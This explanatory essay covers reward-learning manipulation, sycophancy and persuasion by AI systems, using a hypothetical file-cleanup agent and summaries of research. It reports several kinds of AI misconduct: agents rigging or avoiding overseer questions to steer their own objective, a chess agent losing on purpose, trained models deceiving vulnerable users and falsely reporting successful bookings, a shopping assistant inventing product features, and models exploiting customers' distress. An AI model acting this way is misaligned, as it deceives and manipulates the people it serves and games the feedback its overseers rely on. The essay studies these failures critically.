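| Neutral | 50% | 5.5 | 90% |

An agent that maximizes expected reward will ask the leading question. It already understands Ana's habits perfectly, so calibrating her profile wouldn't help.

An agent that applied Bayes' rule to Ana's answer would gain nothing by asking this way. It would account for her tendency to agree to the leading question, so a yes would raise the probability that she wants the files deleted from 50% to only 53%, and a no would lower it to 25%. Weighted by how often she gives each answer, these probabilities average 50%. For any question, this average equals the starting probability, as long as the agent's model of her answers is correct. The incentive arises because the agent's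 designers let her answer decide the objective instead of treating it only as evidence of what she wants.

### A child asks for career advice

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes systems that learn a reward function while maximizing it. In its running example, a child choosing between banking and medicine asks one parent, and that parent's answer becomes the child's reward function. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so it earns a reward of 10, while medicine earns 1. Whether this is a sensible way to learn depends on what the child knows about the parents before asking.

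Suppose the child knows that the parents agree on a career but doesn't know which one. Asking either parent reveals a fact that was settled before the child asked. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable. If Ana and Ben want the same thing and answer equally well, the cleanup agent can ask Ben to avoid interrupting Ana, without affecting what it ends up trying to do.

Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to answer "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable, meaning that the child can't shift the expected conclusion. But it is still influenceable, because the parents disagree half the time, and then the child's career depends on which of them it asked. The cleanup agent would be in the same position if it asked Ben merely because interrupting him carries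 a penalty of 1 instead of 5. Whenever Ana and Ben disagreed, Ana's dislike of interruptions would determine what happens to the files, even though the agent wasn't seeking a particular answer.

In the third version, the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor". This process is riggable because the child can pick a career by picking which parent to ask, and the child learns nothing from the answer. An agent that knows Ana will answer "delete" and Ben will answer "sort" can choose its objective in the same way. Choosing between the two wordings for Ana gives it a weaker form of the same power.

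A riggable process can make a system act against every objective it might have. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 beats the 1 it would get after asking the father, even though asking her makes the outcome worse by the standards of both banking and medicine. With the interruption penalties from before, the cleanup agent would get 10 − 5 = 5 by asking Ana and 1 − 1 = 0 by asking Ben, so it would interrupt Ana, who hates interruptions, to get an answer it could already predict.

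The paper proves that a system with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way. It also proves that, for every riggable process, there are other possible reward functions that would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty, even if the process stayed the same.

### The definitions in formulas

Let h be the complete record of what the system did and observed. Let mu be a possible environment, which includes how each person would respond to each question. A learning process is a rule that gives the probability of each reward function R after each record, P(R given h). It is uninfluenceable if some fixed assignment of reward functions to environments, P(R given mu), produces it:

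P(R given h) = sum over mu of [P(R given mu) × P(mu given h)]

The system's actions then affect only what it finds out about the environment, and the environment determines which reward function is right.

The child with independent parents fails this condition. In one possible family, the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain that banking is right. Since the child could be in this family, that certainty requires banking to be right in this family. By the same reasoning, a child who becomes certain of medicine after asking the father requires medicine to be right in this family. No fixed assignment can satisfy both requirements.

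Being unriggable is a condition on averages. After any record, the system's expected reward function is

E(h) = sum over R of [P(R given h) × R]

and the process is unriggable if

sum over h of [P(h given the policy) × E(h)] is the same for every policy,

both at the start and from any later point. With independent parents, the result is half banking and half medicine whichever parent the child asks. With the two wordings for Ana, it is 0.9 "delete" plus 0.1 "sort" for the leading question and an even mixture for the neutral one, so the process is riggable.

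Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but the chess example in the same paper shows why unriggability alone isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the reward if its opponent wins. White's victory is the objective half the time either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

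Something similar could happen on the shared drive if half the folders are locked, so deleting them takes work, and the other half will soon expire, so saving them takes work. Ana would want the locked folders deleted and the expiring ones saved, while Ben would leave everything alone. If the agent has to pick an overseer before it sees the folder, there is a one-half chance that deletion is the right outcome, whichever overseer it picks. But if it picks Ben, it never has to do anything. A tester who compared only how often the agent ended up with each objective would find no difference between the two overseers.

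Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every record, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The two lead to the same best behavior. For the child with independent parents, the construction works like this:

| Mother's answer | Father's answer | Reward function assigned to this family |
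| --- | --- | --- |
| Banker | Banker | 1.5 × banking − 0.5 × medicine |
| Banker | Doctor | 0.5 × banking + 0.5 × medicine |
| Doctor | Banker | 0.5 × banking + 0.5 × medicine |
| Doctor | Doctor | 1.5 × medicine − 0.5 × banking |

If the mother answers "banker", the first two rows are equally likely and correctly average out to pure banking. But a family of would-be bankers is no reason to count success in medicine against the child. The same theorem implies that some uninfluenceable chess player also loses on purpose. Uninfluenceability stops a system from changing its own objective, but the designers still have to make that objective depend on the right facts.

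### Using an answer the agent can't affect

Any learning process can become uninfluenceable if its designers define the objective by what would have happened under a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward function that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't influence it. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, the agent can write the note itself. But if it refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, writing a note is pointless again. In a formula:

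P(R given mu) = sum over h of [P(h given the default policy and mu) × P(R given h)]

The experiment uses a small simulated grid. The agent starts one step from the father and two steps from the mother, with money one step north and a stethoscope one step south. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1. Entering a parent's square counts as asking that parent, and an agent that has asked nobody gives banking and medicine equal weight. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so its objective is whatever she would have answered. The table shows both agents' scores under that objective.

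| What the agent knows | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's standard | Counterfactual agent's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother will answer "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will answer "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Answers are independent | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
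| Parents agree, but on which career is unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes four steps on a question whose answer it already knows, because only hearing the answer can change its objective. The second row is more worrying because the agent avoids asking. It knows that either parent would answer "doctor", but banking keeps half the weight as long as it doesn't ask. On the shared drive, an agent that expected Ana to answer "sort" could avoid asking her in the same way, and this would look considerate because her profile lists a dislike of interruptions.

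Under the counterfactual remedy, the cleanup agent's objective would be what Ana would have answered to the neutral question. The agent could still send her a one-line question, but it would treat her yes as weak evidence about that longer answer, so it would no longer gain an advantage from leading wording.

The remedy has drawbacks. Somebody has to choose the default, and if the mother's answer is decisive, the father's never matters. A team might not accept that arrangement between Ana and Ben. The agent also has to predict an answer it may never observe, and the paper assumes that the agent knows the relevant probabilities. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers must settle much in advance, including what counts as "asking". This would be awkward for a team that expects to change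 its mind about the drive.

### Language models trained on simulated users

A system can learn to steer its overseers without an explicit reward function. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected conversations with the updated model, and repeated the cycle. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

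When every simulated user could be won over by a harmful reply, harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, for example, the booking tool failed in a way users couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made the personal-problem conversations more realistic by letting only some of the users reward harmful replies. Short background descriptions implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when the vulnerable group was 2% of users, the model learned to recognize its members and encourage their harmful impulses, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions differed in other ways, without the word "gullible" or anything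 like it.

Training rewarded the model for good ratings from every user, with no instruction to give some users' interests less weight. But the rating was a proxy for what was good for the user, and the background description showed the model whose rating it could raise by doing harm. If developers trained the cleanup agent on Ben's approval, its profile of him could likewise show it whether doing harm would raise that approval.

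Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are partly protected from this because a model usually has no information about who will rate its answer. It can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. Interaction-level adaptation removes that protection by giving the system information about the person who will judge it.

They tried two main remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when it made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, making the model look safer than it was. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the false reports of success, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

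Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and toxicity often barely detected the change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the tests detected no change at all. This would be expected if the model misbehaved only with those users and the tests included none of them.

The users in these experiments were language models following prompts, and the researchers concede that one of the four settings was unrealistic. They argue that the concern holds even if only a small minority of real people give ratings like these. That seems plausible, although vulnerability in real people is probably harder to recognize than a sentence in a background description. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behavior from this kind of training.

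### Training on real users

A large-scale example with real users soon followed. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

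OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, including an A/B test in which the small group of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns and was overruled when the A/B test showed that users kept coming back.

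This supports the simulations' suggestion that optimizing for users' approval can make a model worse for them. The simulations also suggested that a model can target particular people, but this case provides little evidence about that. OpenAI reports only that a user's stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, and that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on an even simpler signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they fitted a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a message with a heart. They combined this prediction, at a small or a larger weight, with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting models on real users. The larger weight increased heart reactions by 28% but lowered the model's helpfulness score by 16%. Because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation,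 the model also started ending conversations. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%.

Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Many of these questions were probably offers like "How can I help you further?", so the loss may not matter much. Still, rewarding approval reduced how often the model asked, even though nobody had decided that users wanted fewer questions.

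Training can also teach a model to ask too often. The software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on customers' behavior and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the model learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses in which it edited code started to fall steeply, until the developers noticed and changed the reward. Like the gridworld agent that refused to ask, Composer had learned to decide whether to ask based on how asking affected its score, though a customer might have taken each question for ordinary caution.

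Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real people also makes such tricks harder to get away with, because customers trying to get work done will complain. This probably works when the customer can see the result, as with code that doesn't run. It works less well for Ben, who may never find out that a folder he agreed to delete contained the only copy of something.

One remedy is to collect the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant that knew the products' features and simulated customers who didn't. As the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the customers' actual benefit fell below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the trained assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when none of the options did. When the rating was instead collected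 after a language model had simulated the outcome of the purchase, satisfaction and benefit rose together.

This is a practical method related to the counterfactual remedy. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer about the product, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes, even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate. If Ben rated the cleanup agent a month after a deletion, a reassuring message would help the agent less. But a delayed rating wouldn't correct for messages that had changed what Ben wants.

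Recent models can also tailor pressure to a person without training on that person's ratings. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant and told them to promote an option they would not otherwise have recommended. Fourteen promoted it, and 12 used a customer's stated distress or lack of money as an argument for it. One of the newest, GPT-6.1-sol, almost never complied. The nine open models used a customer's admission of knowing little about the subject to promote the option slightly less often than they used a claim to know a lot, which is mildly reassuring for Ben. The models got their goal from an instruction, not from feedback, so the study shows that training on a badly chosen reward could build on a skill they already have.

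### If the system learns first and acts later

A natural objection is that separating the two stages would avoid all this. The system would first collect answers, then freeze the objective, and only then start maximizing it. Since it wouldn't be optimizing anything while it asked, it would have no reason to prefer one answer to another. Armstrong and colleagues note that learning and optimizing usually do happen at different stages, and their results concern systems that combine the two.

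The objection is right for a single pass. If someone writes the questions in advance and the agent never returns for more answers, it can't rig the feedback. But developers rarely stop after one pass. Williams and colleagues also kept the stages apart within each round, since the model's weights didn't change during a conversation. The incentive operated across rounds, because highly rated replies became more common in the next version, which then collected the next set of ratings. Choosing between finished models by A/B test creates the same incentive more weakly, because developers keep the version that users approve of.

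Freezing the objective also preserves any bias in the answers, which optimization can then increase. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes training against a fixed reward model. In the idealized case, training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(s × reward), where s is the strength of the optimization, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake half the time, and the reward model gives agreement 1 and correction 0.5. After training, the model agrees 62% of the time if s is 1 and 88% of the time if s is 4. If corrections scored higher than agreement, the same training would make agreement less common.

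When Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions that included a user's mistaken belief, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, since that person may share the mistake. Ana and Ben would always rate answers to their own requests. A user who was counting on the two-stage design for protection would then get a worse agent, even though the system does nothing to influence the ratings and so isn't rigging them.

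Strict separation also rules out some safe systems. The value-of-information agent and Freedman and colleagues' teacher-selection system both maximize expected reward while they ask questions, but neither gains by steering the answers. When an agent optimizes therefore matters less than whether a particular answer from Ana can make it better off by its own measure, either during the conversation or the next time somebody trains it.

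## How questions and explanations change the overseer

An agent can change what its overseer wants even when it has nothing to gain from a particular answer. Suppose Ben wants to keep the survey data on Monday, but after four days of the agent's friendly messages about keeping drives tidy, he wants it gone. He truthfully tells the agent so, and the agent deletes the data because it follows the rule "do what this overseer wants". In a riggable learning process, the agent could have chosen its objective by choosing which question to ask. Here the agent has followed Ben's wishes throughout, but its messages have changed them.

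The AI's messages might also make the overseer check less carefully without changing what he wants, so that on Friday he misses mistakes he would have caught on Monday.

### Which Ben to serve

Ben may not have had a settled preference on Monday either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reviews psychological research suggesting that people often build a preference when asked for it. They may choose A over B and then rate B higher, or decide differently when "90% survival" is reworded as "10% mortality". *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that asking for a preference already influences how it forms. Answers can still be informative. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and the first paper accepts that training on it can be defensible.

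Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of the problem. In the usual model of a decision problem, an action changes the state of the world and a single reward function evaluates the result. Their model also lets the action change the person:

P(next state, next theta given state, theta, action)

Theta is the person's "cognitive state", which includes any beliefs, moods or preferences that affect how they evaluate things. Each theta has its own reward function, so the same event can be good under one theta and bad under another.

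Suppose the agent reports to Ben every week, either with a plain list of the folders it wants to delete or with a reassuring summary. Ben starts out cautious and values the list at 2 and the summary at −1. One summary makes him trusting, and he then values further summaries at 4 and the list at 0. A plain list makes him cautious again. Over ten weeks, the totals are:

| Who judges | Always the list | Always the summary |
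| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious Ben judges all ten weeks | 20 | −10 |
| Trusting Ben judges all ten weeks | 0 | 40 |
| Ben judges each week as it happens | 20 | 35 |

Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous because no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. An agent instructed to serve Ben's preferences therefore can't determine what to send from that instruction alone.

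An agent that maximizes Ben's satisfaction week by week will send summaries if it expects to work with him for three weeks or more (7 against 6 for the list). Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple cases in which an action can permanently move a person from one cognitive state to another. If long-run average satisfaction is higher after the move than it could be without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will cause the move. Planning less far ahead does not reliably prevent this kind of behavior, because some kinds of influence raise satisfaction immediately. Clickbait, for example, raises satisfaction today but reduces trust later.

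They compare eight notions of what an aligned system should maximize. The table applies each one to Ben, assuming that without the agent's influence he would get the plain list and stay cautious.

| Notion | Whose judgment counts | What Ben gets | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Ben's at each moment | Summaries | Rewards making him easier to please |
| Final reward | Ben's at the end | Summaries | Ignores all his earlier objections |
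| Initial reward | Ben's at the start | Lists | Can lock in whatever he wanted first |
| Natural shifts | Ben's as he would have developed without the agent | Lists | Gives up on helping him develop further |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ben's at each moment, with his development left unchanged | Lists | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Ben's now, ignoring the future | Lists | Makes the system less capable and still allows quick influence |
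| Privileged reward | That of whichever Ben the designers consider right | Depends on their choice | Somebody has to make that choice |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every Ben he could become, each of whom must be at least as well off as under inaction | Lists | Often only inaction qualifies |

Lists win in most rows, but whether that seems like the right result depends largely on the story behind the numbers. Suppose the "summary" is instead a short course on which files are worth keeping, which Ben finds tedious in the first week and valuable afterwards. The numbers are the same, but an agent that sticks to lists now seems to be failing him. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, and suggest that the formal structure alone may sometimes not be enough to identify the right notion.

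Serving the initial Ben doesn't even guarantee that the agent will leave him as he is. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he comes to dislike.

A privileged reward is what Ben would want if he had full information and time to think. This standard is attractive, but the agent supplies much of Ben's information, so its choice of what to tell him helps determine what he concludes on reflection.

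Another option is to compromise between the different Bens. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to weigh the values of a person's past, present and future selves. With equal weights, the summary scores 15 and the list 10, and the list scores higher only if cautious Ben gets more than 57% of the weight. The paper also warns that an AI that holds people to their present values may prevent experiences that would help them grow. It proposes updating the system's model of the user quickly, so that the model would keep up with Ben's changes, including those the agent caused.

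Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They assume that the system knows everyone's preferences perfectly, so better estimates of what Ben wants wouldn't solve the problem. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

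### What any question or conversation can do

Clarifying questions can improve an assistant's answers, but they also affect how people treat those answers. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half got the assistant's recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance, and two of the three that each person saw broke one of the stated requirements. For example, someone who had chosen to install the lock themselves might get a plan that respected that choice but delivered the lock in two weeks, when the instructions required installation within one.

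| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The effects were small to medium (d = 0.38 for acceptance overall and 0.54 for review time, where d is the difference between groups in standard deviations). Acceptance rose by about as much for faulty recommendations as for correct ones, so the questions made people more accepting but not noticeably better at telling the two apart. At these rates, an assistant that asks questions would have to make a quarter fewer mistakes than one that doesn't for users to accept the same number of them.

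The problem was concentrated in the topics the assistant had asked about. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the recommendations with a mistake on one of those topics and 43% of those with a mistake on another topic, close to the 39% in the group that got no questions. They also named the mistake less often when it concerned a topic they had discussed (23% against 37%). The overall difference between the two groups in how often they named the mistake was small enough to be chance. People who had answered questions felt less need to double-check, although they didn't report trusting the assistant more.

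Zheng and colleagues did not tailor the questions to each person, so these results concern clarifying questions in general. They did tailor the recommendations to people's answers, while the other group got options picked at random. People may therefore have checked less because the assistant asked questions or because the recommendations suited them, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Tailoring still matters because it determines who gets the questions. The cleanup agent asks Ben more often than Ana, so if the effect carries over, Ben's checking will suffer more than Ana's, and he already knows less than she does. After the agent asks him which format to archive the survey data in, he may be less likely to notice that its plan deletes the only original.

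A conversation can also shift people's values, at least briefly. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. After each dilemma, participants completed a third of Schwartz's values questionnaire. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written account of the considerations. The models were instructed to help people think but not to recommend an action, and the prompt named no values.

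Compared with the readers, people who had talked with a model shifted toward personal values over social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (d = 0.37 to 0.51). Most of the shift came from giving more priority to self-enhancement (achievement and power). All three models shifted people in the same direction, and people's opinions of the assistant didn't predict how far they moved. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference from the readers had nearly disappeared.

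The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain part of the shift. The models also had no profile of the person, so this is another finding about conversation in general. But even a shift that lasts for only one task can affect a decision that can't be undone. If discussing the survey data makes Ben care more about his own convenience for half an hour, and he approves the deletion during that time, the data will still be gone after his earlier priorities return.

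*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found longer-lasting effects when the chatbot tried to change people's moral judgments. Fifty-three people rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed half of these scenarios with a chatbot that argued for leniency if they had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. For the other half, a second chatbot kept the conversation on non-moral matters.

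| Chatbot's aim | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More lenient (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Stricter (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| None (same 47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The changes toward leniency and strictness were statistically significant both times, and the control ratings did not change significantly. The paper's summary describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the further movement after the first test could be chance. The persuading chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate the same thing again. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. They also infer that participants didn't notice the persuasion from the fact that participants rated both chatbots as equally likable and convincing,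 which is weaker evidence than asking them would have been.

The chatbot used each person's first rating to choose which way to argue, but the study didn't compare tailored arguments with untailored ones. The study mainly shows what a chatbot with a persuasive goal can do. The cleanup agent isn't supposed to have such a goal, although training on users' approval could give it something similar.

### What tailoring adds

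The experiment closest to Ana and Ben's situation varied the tailoring. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people with stock market experience to rank three drug companies as investments, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of what the person thought. All three companies were reasonable choices.

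The researchers tested two kinds of tailoring, separately and together. Style-based personalization matched the AI's reply length, tone and hedging to the person's personality. Context-based personalization connected the arguments to the person's job, age, household, income and values. The evidence about the companies stayed the same.

With context-based personalization, 59% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35% without it. It also doubled the odds that people moved further toward the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). With style-based personalization, 53% changed their ranking, compared with 41% without it, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Style had no detectable effect on how far people moved toward the AI's view.

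The comparison doesn't prove that tailoring style is harmless. People noticed it much less than tailoring to context, so stronger style tailoring might have had more effect, as might months of use. Tailoring to context changed how people ranked three similar options, but not how likely they said they were to invest in each. The experiment also didn't test whether tailoring to context influences people when the AI isn't arguing for anything.

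The results still suggest that the cleanup agent can more safely use a profile to set a message's length and tone than to choose which consequences to emphasize. It could tell both Ana and Ben, at whatever length suits each of them, that nobody can repeat this survey. But telling Ben "As a newcomer, you would be the one explaining the loss" would use his circumstances to give the same decision more weight.

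Ben may also be easier to influence in general. People with less investment experience felt more influenced (5.1 versus 4.3 on a seven-point scale) and changed their rankings more often (52% versus 39%), though the second difference was not statistically significant after correction. Rahman and colleagues found no reliable evidence that tailoring affected novices more than experts, so Ben may be at a disadvantage even if he and Ana get identical messages.

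### Discovering a preference or creating one

Suppose Ben says, "Delete it, old data isn't worth keeping." The agent, writing for a cautious newcomer, replies that nobody can repeat the survey and that new employees usually get the blame for lost data. Ben changes his mind. The agent may have helped him discover what he already wanted, or it may have given him a new preference.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, doesn't count a change as distortion if the AI helped the user articulate values they already held but hadn't fully examined, or if the change follows naturally from correcting a factual misunderstanding. By these criteria, the first half of the paragraph isn't distortion if Ben thought that someone could easily run the survey again. The remark about blame corrects no mistake about the data, so it avoids distortion only if Ben already cared about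 being blamed. The criterion about existing values is sensible, but the agent doesn't know what Ben already valued.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants support people's control over their own decisions, uses the same distinction in its scoring. An assistant loses 3 points for subtly steering users away from a value they have stated, for instance with unsolicited counterarguments. In a separate part of the test, it loses 7 points for saying nothing about a factual error. The agent should leave Ben's remark alone if it expresses a value, but silence is the worse mistake if the remark rests on a false belief about the survey. The agent can't tell from his sentence which rule applies, so it should probably ask for his reason before giving its own.

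It could also ask a conditional question before explaining: "If nobody could repeat the survey, would you still want to delete the data?" If Ben says he would keep the data in that case, and does so once he learns that the survey can't be repeated, he is applying a preference he had already expressed. But if he says he would delete it anyway, and then changes his mind after reading the paragraph, something other than that fact probably moved him, most likely the remark about blame.

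This check is imperfect because the question itself draws Ben's attention to the possibility of loss and takes more of his time. The check would also classify some welcome changes as created preferences. If Ben spends a month working with raw data and comes to value it for reasons he couldn't have understood beforehand, his earlier answer won't have predicted that. A created preference can be good, but the agent shouldn't treat it as evidence of what Ben wanted before they spoke.

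### If all questioning influences people

A defender of tailored explanations can reply that every question influences the person who answers it. The one-line message Ana gets also reflects a choice of wording, and an agent that had to avoid all influence could never ask anything. This defender would judge influence by whether it pushes the person in a particular direction, whether the agent discloses it, and whether the person later endorses the result.

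The premise is right, and direction is probably the most useful of the three tests. But a message can have a direction even when nobody intends one. The prompt in the values experiment told the models not to take sides, and people still moved the same way. Checking for direction requires comparing people's answers after different versions of a message, and averages can hide the differences. The persuading chatbot in the moral-judgment study lowered high ratings and raised low ones, so an average over everyone would have hidden much of its effect. Similarly, if the cleanup agent talked cautious people into deleting and careless people into keeping, the total number of deletions might not change.

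Disclosure does not reliably stop a message from influencing people. People in the stock experiment noticed when the AI used their circumstances and reported being more influenced (5.2 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale), but it still swayed them. Rahman and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which disclosing that a message was AI-written or personalized, or warning people of its bias, did not remove its effect. Disclosure would be more useful to Ben if he could act on it, for example by pressing a button to see the version Ana would get.

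If a person's later endorsement were enough to justify influencing them, an agent could justify almost any influence by changing the person enough that they approved of it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat more healthily. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so it supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

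Regret is more informative than endorsement. If Ben wishes a month later that he had kept the survey data, something probably went wrong. If he is content, the agent may just have persuaded him well, or he may not have needed the data yet. His contentment would be stronger evidence if he still felt that way after hearing someone other than the agent argue for keeping the data.

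## How language models' judgments shift with the user

Even if Ben never changes his mind and the agent interprets all his answers correctly, the words "patient novice" in its profile of him could affect whether it deletes his folders. This would be direct leakage. Several research groups have looked for similar effects by giving language models the same question with different information about the user. The models' judgments do shift, usually toward agreeing with the user, but it is harder to establish whether their values shift too.

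### One context for the wording and the verdict

A language model receives all its input as one text, called its context. The cleanup agent's context might contain its instructions, Ben's profile, a list of the files in the folder, and his last message. The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, it assigns weights to the earlier tokens and combines information from them in proportion, an operation called attention that a large model repeats in dozens of layers. Nothing in this process reserves the profile for decisions about style, so the profile can affect whether the model writes "delete" or "keep" just as it affects whether the reply is one line or a paragraph. A developer can add the instruction "use the profile only for tone", but this only adds another sentence to the same context, and the model may not follow it.

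Training probably reinforces the connection between a model's tone and its advice. In the text that models learn from, people change both depending on whether they are addressing an expert or a novice. A doctor might be blunter with a colleague than with a patient, and might also suggest a riskier treatment because the colleague knows which complications to watch for. A model learns the blunter tone and the riskier advice from the same examples, and nothing in them shows that a developer wants only the tone.

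*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured models' attention directly, using 1,700 test questions written from 20 people's long conversations. It tested six models without any memory of the user and with four different memory systems. Per token, the models paid more than twice as much attention to the remembered material as to the user's question. The memory systems also retrieved personal details for questions that had nothing to do with the user. However, attention weights show only what a model draws on, and a model could attend closely to a profile just to get the tone right.

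The models' answers also changed. With memory, overall scores fell by 26% to 61%, but about half of the test concerns repetitive answers, which are weak evidence about judgment. Two smaller parts of 100 questions each are more relevant. One tests whether a model corrects a user's factual error, and the other tests whether it automatically takes the user's side in a moral or social dispute. On a scale where 100 means complete resistance, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 81 to between 38 and 44 for factual errors and from 83 to between 43 and 51 for disputes, depending on the memory system.

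### Agreeing with a user's mistakes

A drop like this could come from knowing about the user, from having a longer context, or from something else that memory adds. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these causes. The experiment measured inappropriate agreement, or endorsing a user's claim or self-assessment when the context calls for correction. If Ana correctly says that a folder is a duplicate, the agent should agree. Agreeing is a failure only when she is wrong or has too little evidence.

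Their test set, SycoDrift, contains 3,298 messages from 953 fictional people. A language model wrote each message around something in the person's profile that makes disagreement awkward, such as credentials applied to an unrelated subject. For example, Ana might write, "I've managed research archives for twelve years, so trust me, privacy law doesn't cover old surveys." The researchers gave the messages to 14 models in 13 conditions, changing only the text before the message. Another language model judged the responses, using notes on whether each claim was sound.

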